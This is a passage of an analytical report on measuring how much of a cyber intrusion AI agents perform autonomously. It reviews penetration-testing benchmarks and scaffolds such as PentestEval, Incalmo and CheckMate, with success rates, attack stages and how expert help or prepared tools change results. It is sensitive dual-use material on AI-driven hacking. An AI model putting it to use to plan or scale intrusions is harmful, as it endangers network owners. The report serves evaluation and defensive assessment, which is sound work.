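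People sometimes do their share of the work faster than before. The invented intrusion took 10 hours instead of 50, which happens to match the fivefold limit at 80 percent. But the AI took 9 of those hours, and people spent 1 hour on steps that would have taken an expert 10, because they had old material to reuse.

AI can also create new human work. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, lists four kinds: specifying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting errors, and breaking the task into pieces the agent can handle. If checking the AI's work added 5 hours to the original 10 hours of human work, an instant AI would make a 50-hour intrusion only 3.3 times faster. In Liang's model, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task as long as a fixed fraction of decisions needs a person. Better agents reduce the proportion, but human effort stops growing with the task only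 when the agent can do everything. Liang's simulations follow from the model's assumptions and do not test them. The assumption that a person must inspect the output is weak for many steps of an intrusion, because the AI can check the result itself, for example by trying a stolen password.

### Running many operations at once

Amdahl's speed limit applies to a job of fixed size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the work in three programs was sequential, so Amdahl's argument would have allowed speed-ups of at most 125 to 250. The measured speed-ups were 1,016 to 1,021. Gustafson's explanation was that people give a more powerful computer a bigger problem, and the sequential part hardly grows.

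An attacker can do something similar by starting more intrusions while the first is running. With a fan-out of 10, one operator could run ten at once and finish them all in roughly the time one used to take, though no single intrusion would finish sooner. Speed matters most to a defender who has to stop one particular intrusion, but the total number may matter more to a government that has to prepare for many.

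Gustafson's reasoning applies fully only if the human work doesn't grow with the number of targets. A group can spread the hours spent on a playbook over many intrusions, but an approval usually covers only one. If 8 of the 10 human hours go into reusable material and 2 into decisions about the particular target, twenty intrusions need 8 + (20 × 2) = 48 human hours, or 2.4 each. The average falls as the group adds intrusions, but it cannot drop below 2 hours.

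Adding agents to a single intrusion may not speed it up much, because some steps have to wait for others. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five agents on sets of 20 programming tasks. When most of the tasks were independent, larger teams finished sooner, though for two of the three models the gain stayed clearly below the limit set by Amdahl's law. When most tasks depended on earlier ones, extra agents hardly helped. Movement through a network is often sequential too. Separate intrusions mostly don't depend on each other, so they are easier to run side by side.

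### Waiting for approval

The operator may need two minutes to approve a step but take eight hours to see the request. In the overnight example above, the wait turned a 10-hour intrusion into an 18-hour one, although human work hardly changed. A measure based only on the time people spend working would leave out nearly all of this delay.

Waiting gets worse when one person supervises several agents. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones each. Waits averaged 82 seconds while the operator worked out and sent a solution, 35 seconds in a queue behind another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the last two kinds of waiting to the fan-out formula:

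fan-out = unattended time / (human time + waiting time) + 1

Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones one person could manage by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software that supported the operator. Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages are uncertain. If each invented intrusion spent an hour waiting for its operator, on top of the 9 unattended hours and 1 hour of human work, its fan-out would drop from 10 to 5.5.

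Better scheduling can reduce the total burden of asking a person for help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, with separate penalties for interrupting the person, using their time to answer, and delaying each task. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. If they are available in one period out of ten, an answer takes ten periods to arrive on average, even with no other questions in the queue. An agent with other work to do may therefore do better to ask early and keep working while it waits. In 864 simulated cases, the paper's scheduling method lowered the total penalty by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with three standard rules.

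A decision point can thus delay an attacker hardly at all or for most of a day, depending on when the agent asks and whether anyone is there to answer. To tell these cases apart, the investigator needs to know when the agent asked, when the person answered and when the agent resumed, along with anything the agent did in between.

### What a report must state

A report that gives an autonomy share has to name the base and give both numbers in the fraction. For example, it should give "40 of 50 expert-equivalent hours" rather than just "80 percent", so that readers can check and recalculate the share. It should also give the start and end points of the operation, because whether it counts the choice of target can change the share on every base.

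The report should also state who gets credit for a step that the AI proposed and a person approved, whether idle time and supervision count, and how it counts the hours people spent on playbooks and scaffolds. It should say whether the numbers come from logs, interviews or estimates, and give a range for any estimates. If it covers several operations, it should say whether it includes the failed ones. Kolluri and colleagues, for example, add up interventions only for tasks that the agent completed, because they expect a person would have stopped the others.

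One base is seldom enough, so a usable statement about the invented intrusion would be that the AI did 40 of 50 expert-equivalent hours, from choosing the target to copying the last file, and took 1 of 5 committing decisions. It would also specify that a step counts as human if a person made the choice, that a committing decision counts as human if a person approved it, and that the hours are estimates that exclude building the scaffold.

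## Testing one phase at a time with inputs prepared by experts

In a test, the tester controls who does each phase, so the test can show whether the AI could have done the parts of an intrusion that people did, such as the 4 hours of movement in the invented intrusion. A record of an intrusion can't show this. In expert substitution, experts do some phases or supply prepared material for them, and the AI does the others.

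The simplest design tests one phase at a time. An expert first carries out the whole intrusion on a practice network and saves their progress at the end of each phase, including notes on the target and any accounts or machines they control. To test movement inside the network, for example, the tester restores the network to the moment after the expert gained initial access and gives the AI the expert's notes. The AI does this phase alone, and the tester scores it against a criterion set in advance, such as reaching a certain machine. The tester then starts the next phase from the expert's saved progress, whether or not the AI succeeded.

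Restarting the agent from the expert's position before each phase gives evidence about all of them. In an unassisted run, an agent that can't break in never reaches the point where it could show whether it can find the right files.

### PentestEval

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PentestEval*, applied this method to attacks on websites. Their benchmark has 346 tasks in 12 scenarios, each a vulnerable web system modelled on real incidents. They divide an attack into six stages:

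1. Information collection records what is visible from outside, such as software versions and accessible pages.
2. Weakness gathering searches for flaws that might affect the target.
3. Weakness filtering discards those whose conditions the target doesn't meet.
4. Attack decision-making ranks the rest by how useful they would be for the next step.
5. Exploit generation writes a script or command that uses the chosen weakness.
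6. Exploit revision repairs that script or command if it produces an error.

In the first stage, which is rule-based, a fixed set of scanning tools compiles a profile of the target without any language model. Yang and colleagues tested models only on the other five stages because those require expert analysis. Every model also starts from the same profile, but the benchmark doesn't measure how well AI collects information. The scenarios end once the attacker controls the target server, so the benchmark doesn't cover movement through a network or data theft either.

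Two certified penetration testers built the scenarios. Three other experts then each attacked every scenario, without communicating, until they succeeded. All five reviewed and retested the solutions, merged those that overlapped and settled conflicts by majority vote. The three attackers had mostly agreed before the merging. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was above 0.85 at every stage and 0.98 for which weakness to try next.

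In the stage tests, each model received the experts' answer to the previous stage. The table shows the scores Yang and colleagues report, on a scale where 1 is best.

| Model | Gathering | Filtering | Decision-making | Exploit generation | Exploit revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
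| GPT-OSS-120b | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

Each column is scored differently. For gathering and filtering, the score is the number of weaknesses on both the model's list and the experts' list, divided by the number on at least one of them. For decision-making, it is the correlation between the model's and the experts' rankings, multiplied by the overlap between their top choices. In one scenario, Qwen-Plus ranked the weaknesses almost as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.976, but scored 0.325 because it gave top priority to only one of the experts' three top choices. Exploit generation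 counts attempts that achieved their intended effect. Exploit revision requires only that faulty code run without errors after up to five repairs, which is much easier to achieve.

The models were weak at decision-making. Ranking the flaws only by their published severity scores did about as well (0.245) as the average model. The models tended to judge each flaw by itself and overlook that one step had to come before another, such as logging in as an administrator before using a flaw that only administrators can reach.

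Some of the other low scores may have more to do with the set-up. Claude 3.7 was limited to 1,024 tokens per reply, fewer than any other model, which may have cut off its longer scripts. About half of the filtering errors came from misreading version ranges written in mathematical symbols, but models handled the same ranges correctly when they were written in plain words. How an expert writes up one phase can therefore change how capable the AI seems in the next.

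Yang and colleagues also ran whole attacks with GPT-4o, three times per scenario, for a total of 36 runs per method. A pipeline that went through the stages in order succeeded in 31 percent of its runs. PentestGPT, a system that advises a human tester, succeeded in 39 percent when security experts carried out its suggestions and 31 percent when an agent replaced them. Two fully autonomous systems, PentestAgent and VulnBot, succeeded in 3 and 6 percent.

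*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) cites the benchmark as showing success of at most 31 percent "even when per-stage scores are high". The 31 percent is correct for attacks without human help, but stage averages between 0.25 and 0.62 are not high. Multiplying the stage scores doesn't predict success either, because a model can miss most of the experts' list and still succeed if it finds one path that works. GPT-4o's first four scores multiply to less than 2 percent, but the pipeline achieved 31 percent with the same model.

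These percentages are also out of date. The newest model in the table came out in August 2025, well before the model that completed AISI's 32-step range without help.

The most informative experiment replaced parts of the pipeline's work with experts' answers. Using their answers for the gathering stage raised success from 31 to 50 percent. Adding their answers for filtering raised it to 53 percent, and adding those for decision-making raised it to 67 percent. Yang and colleagues did not replace exploit generation, because a correct exploit is already a successful attack. Since experts had done three of the five stages, the 67 percent figure mainly measures how well GPT-4o could write exploits when told which weakness to use, not how often an autonomous agent would succeed.

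The exact gains are uncertain because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. With expert gathering, the paper reports success in all three runs for five scenarios and in one or two runs for another five. That makes at least 20 of 36 runs, or 56 percent, but the reported rate is 50 percent. The counts for the other two expert arrangements also disagree with their reported rates, and imply at least 58 and 72 percent. Both sets of figures show a clear improvement over the unaided pipeline.

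### Starting with an ordinary user account

PentestEval mainly supplies information from earlier stages, but a tester can also supply access. In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) gave an agent an ordinary user's name and password on a Linux machine and asked it to gain full administrator rights. This step, known as privilege escalation, commonly follows a break-in. The benchmark has 12 machines, each with one planted weakness, and the testers create a fresh copy for every run so that no traces of earlier attempts remain.

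A professional with seven years' experience had about five minutes per machine and solved 9 of the 12. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo solved 4. When Happe and colleagues gave both the same single hint for each machine, as a human tester might, GPT-4-Turbo solved 8 and the professional solved 11.

When experts give the AI a hint, they do a small part of its work in that phase, because the hint narrows the search. How much it narrows the search depends on the wording. Most of the hints name a type of weakness, as a checklist would, but two identify the exact file or folder involved.

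The large effect of hints suggests that these agents struggled more with finding weaknesses than with using them. Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, reached the same conclusion from newer tests on the same machines. Without hints, none of their models searched for passwords in files, although human testers routinely do. But finding a weakness also includes recognising it. On one machine, every model listed the vulnerable program in its output and then pursued harmless ones, a problem that an expert who only ran the search would not have fixed.

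The fixed starting point limits what the scores mean. The agent never has to obtain the account, and with only one machine in the test, it can't move to others afterwards. A perfect score would show that AI can do this phase once a person or another program has done the earlier ones.

### Two ways to find the weakest phase

To find which phase limits an AI agent, a tester can have the AI carry out one phase while experts do the rest. This shows whether the AI can do that phase when the others go well. The tester can also have experts do one phase and leave the rest to the AI, which shows how much the whole operation would gain from an expert taking over only that phase.

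Suppose an invented agent attempts an intrusion with four phases. From a good starting position, it completes reconnaissance 90 percent of the time, initial access 80 percent, movement 30 percent and data collection 90 percent. Suppose also that experts always succeed and that success in one phase doesn't affect the chances in the next. Without help, the agent completes the intrusion in

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 19.4 percent

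of attempts. The table shows what each design would find.

| Phase | Success if the AI does only this phase | Success if an expert does only this phase | Gain from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 90% | 21.6% | 2.2 points |
| Initial access | 80% | 24.3% | 4.9 points |
| Movement | 30% | 64.8% | 45.4 points |
| Data collection | 90% | 21.6% | 2.2 points |

If an expert does the movement phase, the success rate rises from 19 to 65 percent, while expert help in any other phase barely changes it. If the four phases would take an expert 50 hours, 16 of them for movement, the AI's autonomy share is still 68 percent, measured by expert-equivalent effort. Leaving everything to the AI would raise that share to 100 percent but lower the success rate to 19 percent. A group with one skilled person might therefore choose to have that person do the movement phase.

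Both designs point to movement here, and with these assumptions they always agree, but in practice they may not. If the AI writes muddled reconnaissance notes, experts in the later phases may work them out and succeed anyway, so the first design would give its reconnaissance a good score. In the second design the AI has to use its own notes, so having an expert write better ones might help it a great deal.

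### Why the gains don't add up

The four gains in the table sum to 54.5 points, but replacing all four phases would raise success by 80.6 points, from 19.4 to 100 percent. The gap is larger when two phases are weak. If the agent also had only a 30 percent chance of initial access, it would complete 7 percent of intrusions without help. An expert in either weak phase would add 17 points, but experts in both would add 74. Testing only single replacements would therefore badly underestimate how much two experts could add.

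Hints and changes to the scaffold interacted in a similar way in the privilege-escalation tests. Probst and colleagues gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, hints and a set of five techniques, such as making it analyse each result before acting. The model solved 1 of the 12 machines with neither, 2 with hints alone, 2 with the techniques alone and 8 with both. The hints indicated where to look, and the techniques helped the model act on them. The researchers counted a machine as solved if any of three runs succeeded, so luck may explain small differences, but probably not the increase from 2 to 8.

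Gains can also overlap. In the tests by Happe and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo solved 4 machines without hints or a running summary of what it had learned, 8 with hints alone, and 8 with the summary alone. With both it solved 10, fewer than the 12 it would have solved if the two gains had added up.

An expert's contribution can make the result worse. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) looked for faults in a system that writes captions for images. One part of the system listed objects and activities, a second wrote candidate captions and a third chose the best. People corrected the output of one part, and the system continued from there. Correcting the first part improved the results by 18 percent, the second by 3 percent and the third by 27 percent, although the designers had expected more from fixing the first part than the third. But for a picture of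 a teddy bear wearing glasses, removing a wrongly detected computer from the list made the caption worse, because the second part rated a bear with glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead. Similarly, an agent adapted to its own patchy notes might do worse with an expert's notes.

To measure every interaction, a tester has to try every combination. Each phase can be done by an expert or the AI, so *n* phases have 2ⁿ arrangements. At 36 runs per arrangement, as in PentestEval, four phases would take 576 runs (16 arrangements) and six would take 2,304 (64 arrangements). PentestEval tested only 4 of the 8 arrangements for its three replaceable stages, always adding experts in the same order. The 3-point gain from expert filtering was therefore measured only after an expert had done the gathering, and it might be larger or smaller with the AI's own list.

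With results for all the combinations, a tester can divide the total gain fairly between the phases. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, did this for four modules of AI agents, using another model in place of the expert. They tested all 16 combinations and calculated each module's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. For phases, it is the average gain from handing a phase to an expert, taken over every order in which the tester could hand them over:

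φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is a set of phases that experts already do, *v* is the success rate with that set, and the sum covers every set that leaves out phase *i*. For the invented agent, the values are 57 points for movement, 12 for initial access and 6 each for reconnaissance and data collection, which add up to the full gain of 81.

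A Shapley value is an average, so it doesn't describe any particular team. A group with only one expert would care about the 45 points from replacing movement alone. A tester who can't run every combination could replace each phase alone and each pair of phases. For six phases, that takes 22 arrangements instead of 64, including the one without experts, and would miss only interactions among three or more phases.

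### The objection to preset starting states

In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a review of automated penetration testing, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) object that preset starting states are idealised and that testing stages in isolation cuts off information that would carry over in a real attack. They argue that such tests can't show whether an agent could plan and complete a full intrusion.

A test that starts with a finished list of weaknesses would not detect whether a system goes back to look for more when an attack reveals a new clue. In one PentestEval scenario, the first successful attack returned a piece of the website's source code, which revealed a hidden page that could give the attacker control. To use the page, a system had to notice the clue and return to gathering weaknesses. The pipeline did so, while PentestGPT found the page only after its other attempts had failed and PentestAgent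 missed it.

Peng and colleagues also have evidence from their own experiments that agents often fail to connect steps. In a challenge that required combining several weaknesses, about one in six attempts completed the chain. The others either didn't find all the weaknesses or couldn't combine them.

A starting position prepared by an expert may also be unrealistically free of problems that the AI might have caused by getting there itself, such as locked accounts or alerted defenders. But it can also put the AI at a disadvantage, because the AI has to work from someone else's notes, which may lack a detail it would have recorded.

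The objection is right about full intrusions, but isolating a phase also makes these tests useful for diagnosis. If an agent fails after receiving correct information and working access, its mistakes in earlier phases can't be the cause. Peng and colleagues accept that stage tests are better for finding bottlenecks, while end-to-end tests are better for judging planning and execution across a whole attack.

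Testers can recover much of the missing information by starting each phase twice, once from the expert's position and once from the AI's own earlier work, including its log. Suppose the invented agent completes data collection in 90 percent of attempts from the expert's position but 60 percent from its own. The 30-point gap comes from problems carried over from the agent's earlier work, such as poor notes or an account with too few permissions. A third start, with the AI's access but the expert's notes, would help show which of these caused the gap. If the agent does better from its own position, the expert's notes probably left out something useful.

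This comparison has to use the same scenarios for every type of starting position, because the AI's own positions exist only in scenarios where it got through the earlier phases, and those are probably the easier ones. The AI's own positions may also be scarce. The invented agent reaches data collection in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 21.6 percent of attempts, so 100 unassisted runs would provide only about 22 positions from which to test that phase.

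## Dividing planning from execution between people and AI

People and AI can also divide an intrusion so that one side decides what to do next in every phase and the other carries it out. This split helps show whether an agent fails because it chooses badly or because it gets the commands wrong. Experts often do the human part before the run begins, by writing a plan for the AI to follow or building software that carries out the AI's choices, and nobody intervenes afterwards.

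### The AI plans and prepared software executes

In Incalmo, a system from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, a language model plans the attack (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, *Incalmo*, 2025). The model chooses among five high-level tasks: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher permissions, searching a machine for useful information, and exfiltrating data. Components built by experts turn each task into commands, using fixed procedures and a library of known attack methods but no language model. Other prepared software tracks what the attack has found and suggests possible routes through the network, so the model doesn't do all the analysis itself.

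The first version, from January 2025, is now mainly of historical interest because it used 2024-generation models. According to Anthropic's summary of the results, models with Incalmo fully compromised 5 of 10 simulated networks and partly compromised 4 more. Without it, they copied only a single file from one network.

For the current version, Singer and colleagues built 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines, with no defenders. On each network, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 five trials of up to 75 minutes with Incalmo and five with an ordinary command line and a prompt written with an expert's help. The table shows on how many networks the model met each standard of success. A key asset is a sensitive file or control of an important machine.

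| Standard | With Incalmo | With a command line |
|---|---|---|
| At least one key asset in any trial | 37 | 3 |
| At least one key asset in all five trials | 28 | 0 |
| At least half of the key assets, all trials combined | 21 | 0 |
| Every key asset, all trials combined | 9 | 0 |

The headline result of 37 against 3 uses the loosest of the four standards, but Incalmo is far ahead on all of them. Its successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most 15 dollars in model fees.

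Singer and colleagues read the logs of the command-line runs on two networks to find out what had gone wrong. Depending on the model, 47 to 90 percent of the commands were irrelevant to the attack, and 6 to 41 percent of the relevant ones were incorrect. The models were therefore bad at both planning and execution. Incalmo probably helped with both, because a planner with only five options has fewer irrelevant actions to choose from.

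In further tests on 10 of the networks, the researchers replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 smaller ready-made actions, and none of the 10 models tested succeeded on any network. These actions closely matched the ones that Incalmo's own components use, so the models had working tools but lacked the experts' knowledge of how to combine them, which was built into the five tasks. Removing access to the software that tracked findings and suggested routes had a smaller effect, and models succeeded on 1 to 5 fewer networks.

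The choice of model mattered much less. With the full system, each of the 10 models succeeded on 6 to 9 of the 10 networks. Small models with Incalmo did better than large ones with a command line on 9 of the 10 networks. Singer and colleagues conclude that the level of abstraction matters more than model size. Their evidence supports this for the models of that time, on networks whose weaknesses Incalmo's library covered.

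They also tried letting Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out the tasks on three networks. The system still succeeded on all three when the model took over only the component for moving between machines, but it failed on all three when the model took over all five components. The researchers limited the model to 10 interactions per task to save money, so it might have done better with more.

Some failures were clearly planning errors by the model. On the three networks where Incalmo never succeeded, the attacker had to scan from both inside and outside the network, and the model apparently didn't account for the two scans giving different results. On other networks, the model sometimes stopped after obtaining one key asset.

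### Later models with fewer prepared tools

Newer models can do some of this work without Incalmo. One test network imitates that of Equifax, the American credit-reporting company whose data attackers stole in 2017. With only a command line and standard tools, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to complete this simulation and stopped before it had scanned the target network. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed it under the same conditions in 2 of 5 trials. In *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model instantly recognised a publicised flaw and wrote code to exploit it without looking anything up.

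Even so, without Incalmo, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on 5 of 9 test networks. Its success on the Equifax network may also have been less complete than that of the older Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo. Anthropic's comparison lists at least 2 stolen database files for Sonnet 4.5 alone and 48 for Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo.

Claude Opus 4.6 got further in tests reported in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026). It ran for 60 minutes on each of eight networks from the same benchmark, using a general hacking scaffold and standard tools. The operator gave no tactical guidance and at most told the agent to continue when it paused. The agent captured 67 of the 164 flags that mark key assets, or 41 percent.

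That 41 percent counts assets, while Incalmo's 37 of 40 counts networks, so the two figures are not comparable. Opus 4.6 succeeded on at least 6 of the 8 networks by Incalmo's loosest standard, though some were smaller than any of Incalmo's 40. These results also depend on the networks having no defenders. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put an AI defender on every machine in two of the networks, the agent captured no flags, after taking 6 of 6 on one and 20 of 30 on the other without defenders.

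### A person plans and the AI executes

*Autonomous Adversary*, the May 2026 paper on movement between machines, includes the reverse arrangement, in which an expert writes the plan and the AI works out and runs the commands. Its two scenarios take place in a simulated company network where the attacker already controls one machine. The expert's plan has 9 tasks for the simpler scenario and 10 for the harder one, which involves more moves between machines.

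The researchers compared three modes. In the expert-defined mode, the agent receives the expert's tasks in order, with a check for each. In the self-scaffolded mode, the agent writes its own list of tasks and its own criteria for success. In the fully autonomous mode, it receives only the objective and whatever information is visible from its starting position. The table shows how many of the tasks on the list the agent completed, out of the total.

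| Scenario and model | Fully autonomous | Self-scaffolded | Expert-defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16/20 | 10/20 | 9/9 |
| Simpler: Claude Opus 4.5 | 5/20 | 19/20 | 9/9 |
| Simpler: GPT-5.1 | 2/10 | 6/13 | 9/9 |
| Simpler: Gemini 3 Pro | 4/11 | 5/9 | 3/9 |
| Simpler: DeepSeek V3.2 | No result | 2/10 | 1/9 |
| Harder: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10/20 | 4/20 | 6/10 |
| Harder: Claude Opus 4.5 | 7/20 | 8/20 | 6/10 |
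| Harder: GPT-5.1 | 3/16 | 2/15 | 5/10 |
| Harder: Gemini 3 Pro | 3/11 | 2/11 | 4/10 |

With the expert's plan, three of the five models completed every task in the simpler scenario. No model completed the harder one, so a good plan did not solve every problem with execution. Some tasks took many attempts even when the agent had the right plan. In one run, one task took nine attempts and 11 minutes.

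Completion rates can't be compared directly across the modes, because the agents wrote their own task lists in two of them. An agent can raise its rate by listing many easy tasks. Sonnet 4.5 completed 80 percent of its own list in the fully autonomous mode but never reached the protected file that was the goal. In the self-scaffolded mode, Opus 4.5 failed to obtain an administrator's password, which was one of its 20 tasks, but found another way to the file. Counting how often the agent reached the goal would be a better way to compare modes.

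Each result in the table is also the best of several runs, and the paper doesn't give how many runs there were. An agent that completes a scenario in 30 percent of runs, for example, has an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five. The figures therefore show an agent's best performance, which matters if an attacker can keep trying, but they are not success rates for a single attempt.

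In every mode, a second copy of the same model judged whether each task had succeeded. The scoring is more reliable in the expert-defined mode because people checked all the verdicts against the logs, which they did not do in the other modes. In the self-scaffolded mode, the agent had also written the success criteria, so the same model set the tasks, attempted them and marked the results.

The AI needed far less time and far fewer tokens when it had the expert's plan. Sonnet 4.5 finished the simpler scenario in 17 minutes with the plan, but in the fully autonomous mode it ran for 199 minutes and used nearly ten times as many tokens. These figures exclude the expert's time. The expert also knew which weaknesses the network contained and listed the steps in an order that would work, so much of the search was done before the run started.

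*Autonomous Adversary* argues that the prepared components in Incalmo's approach hide agents' trouble with issuing commands and recovering from errors. This objection is fair if Incalmo's scores are used to measure the model, but weaker if they are used to estimate what an attacker with both the model and the components could do.

### A planning program in charge

In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave most of the planning to a conventional program. Classical planning is an older branch of AI in which people describe each action by its preconditions and effects, and a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. For example, the precondition for logging in to a machine is knowing a valid password, and the effect is access to an account.

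Classical planning programs need the effects of every action specified in advance, but an attacker can't know what a scan will find. In Wang and colleagues' system, CheckMate, a language model reads the result of an action and translates it into facts the planner can use. The planner then works out which actions are possible, the model picks one, and an AI agent executes it using a prepared command.

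Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 targets drawn at random from Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable software. They defined eleven milestones and judged by hand which ones each run reached. The first is finding the services that run on the target, the fourth is obtaining a way to exploit a flaw, and the seventh is opening an interactive session with an ordinary user's permissions. The last four cover gaining higher permissions, moving to other machines, and obtaining passwords or private data. Many targets may offer no way to reach these last four milestones, because each target simulates flaws in a single application. The benchmark therefore mostly tests reconnaissance and initial access.

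CheckMate reached the seventh milestone in 88 percent of its attempts, while earlier systems rarely got past the fourth. Wang and colleagues report that CheckMate improved success rates by more than 20 percent over the next best system, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5.

On 20 targets that both leading systems could break into, CheckMate took 7.75 minutes and cost $0.68 on average. The reported savings of 54 percent in time and 53 percent in cost imply about 17 minutes and $1.45 for Claude Code. This comparison leaves out the targets on which either system failed, so it doesn't give the cost of a typical attempt. CheckMate was also more consistent, succeeding in all three runs of every task, while Claude Code did so on only 75 percent of the tasks.

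Wang and colleagues did not test the prepared commands without the planner, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each. They did give Claude Code a searchable database of more than 14,000 specialised tools and templates, and separately had it keep a structured plan. Both versions were slower and more expensive than CheckMate.

Claude Code also contains human work, because Anthropic's engineers built its scaffold. When Wang and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 in a different agent program, the model failed to reach the third milestone on any task. A test of an "out-of-the-box" agent therefore still includes a good deal of preparation by other people.

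### Counting the work people did beforehand

In all these designs, people contributed skill before the run and then left the system alone. The table shows who did what, using the same four functions as the record of an intrusion.

| Design | Gathered information | Analysed it | Decided | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incalmo | Prepared software | Prepared software and AI | AI, from five prepared tasks | Prepared software |
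| Expert's plan | AI | AI | Mostly a person, in advance | AI |
| CheckMate | AI, with prepared commands | AI and planning program | AI, from the program's options | AI, with prepared commands |

An investigator who looked only for human interventions would give each of these cases an autonomy share of 100 percent. The investigator could ignore the earlier human work, spread it over all the runs that use it, or report it separately.

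Suppose experts spend 200 hours preparing a plan and tools. Each run then does work that would take an expert 50 hours, and nobody intervenes. If *E* is the expert-equivalent hours in a run, *P* the hours of preparation and *N* the number of runs, spreading the preparation gives

autonomy share = *E* / (*E* + *P*/*N*)

| Treatment | Used in 1 run | Used in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the preparation | 100% | 100% |
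| Spread it over the runs | 20% | 96% |
| Report it separately | 100% during the run, after 200 hours of preparation | 100% during each run, after 200 hours of preparation shared by 100 runs |

Ignoring the preparation is reasonable if the question is whether an intrusion can proceed with nobody present. A defender responding to it may not care how long the attackers prepared. But ignoring preparation would also credit the AI with 100 percent of an intrusion in which it followed a script that experts had written for a single target.

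Spreading the preparation hours across runs is better for estimating how much labour AI saves. With one run, the experts spend 200 hours to avoid 50 hours of work. They break even after 4 runs. After 100 runs, the preparation comes to 2 hours per run, a saving of 96 percent, so a group limited only by expert labour could carry out 25 times as many intrusions as before.

Choosing *N* is awkward because nobody can know the final number of runs when the first one takes place. The share for the first run also rises from 20 to 96 percent as the group carries out the other 99, although nothing about the first run has changed. An average of 2 hours is misleading about who could do this, because the experts must spend all 200 hours before the first run. A group with only a few hours of expert help could not start unless someone else had already published suitable tools. Singer and colleagues published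 Incalmo's code, so later users need to spend time only on learning and adapting it.

Adapting tools can use up most of the labour saved. Anthropic cautions that researchers built some of Incalmo's tools for the test scenarios, and that attackers would need new ones to threaten real networks. Suppose that in the invented case, 150 of the 200 hours go into reusable tools and 50 into work that experts must repeat for each target. Over 100 targets, preparation takes 1.5 + 50 = 51.5 hours per run. The autonomy share drops from 96 to 49 percent, and the group spends slightly more labour than experts would need to carry out the intrusions by hand.

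Reporting the preparation separately is usually best. If the report also states how many runs have used the material so far, readers can work out the other two figures. However, people may quote the 100 percent figure and leave out the rest.

The hours people spent on preparation are often unknown. Singer and colleagues report that Incalmo has about 8,000 lines of code, but not how long it took to write. Investigators of real attacks usually know even less about how the attackers prepared, as with the scaffold behind the 2025 espionage campaign. The report should then give a range or mark the hours as unknown, because leaving them out counts them as zero.

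Hours of preparation also don't show which steps the prepared material carried out. If software written by experts executed steps worth 30 of the 50 hours in the invented run, the AI executed only 20 hours' worth, or 40 percent. Using the software in another 1,000 runs would lower the preparation time per run, but the software would still be executing those steps. The record therefore needs "prepared material" as a third possible entry beside "person" and "AI". Readers could then distinguish the two models that completed the Equifax simulation without anyone intervening. Sonnet 3.5 relied on Incalmo's components to break in and move between machines, while Sonnet 4.5 wrote the commands itself.

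## Counting and limiting human help during a run

In the designs above, experts finished their work before the run began. People can also help while an agent is working, by restarting it, answering its questions or telling it what to try next. An assisted run is a test run in which a person may help in these ways under stated rules.

Wang and colleagues, who built CheckMate, argue that rigorous evaluation should minimize human involvement for consistency and fairness. This makes sense for comparing agents, because a skilled helper can make a weak agent look strong. But attackers can help their agents as much as they like, so a test without help may understate what a person and an agent can do together. An assisted test can measure that, provided the testers control and count the help.

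### Setting the rules

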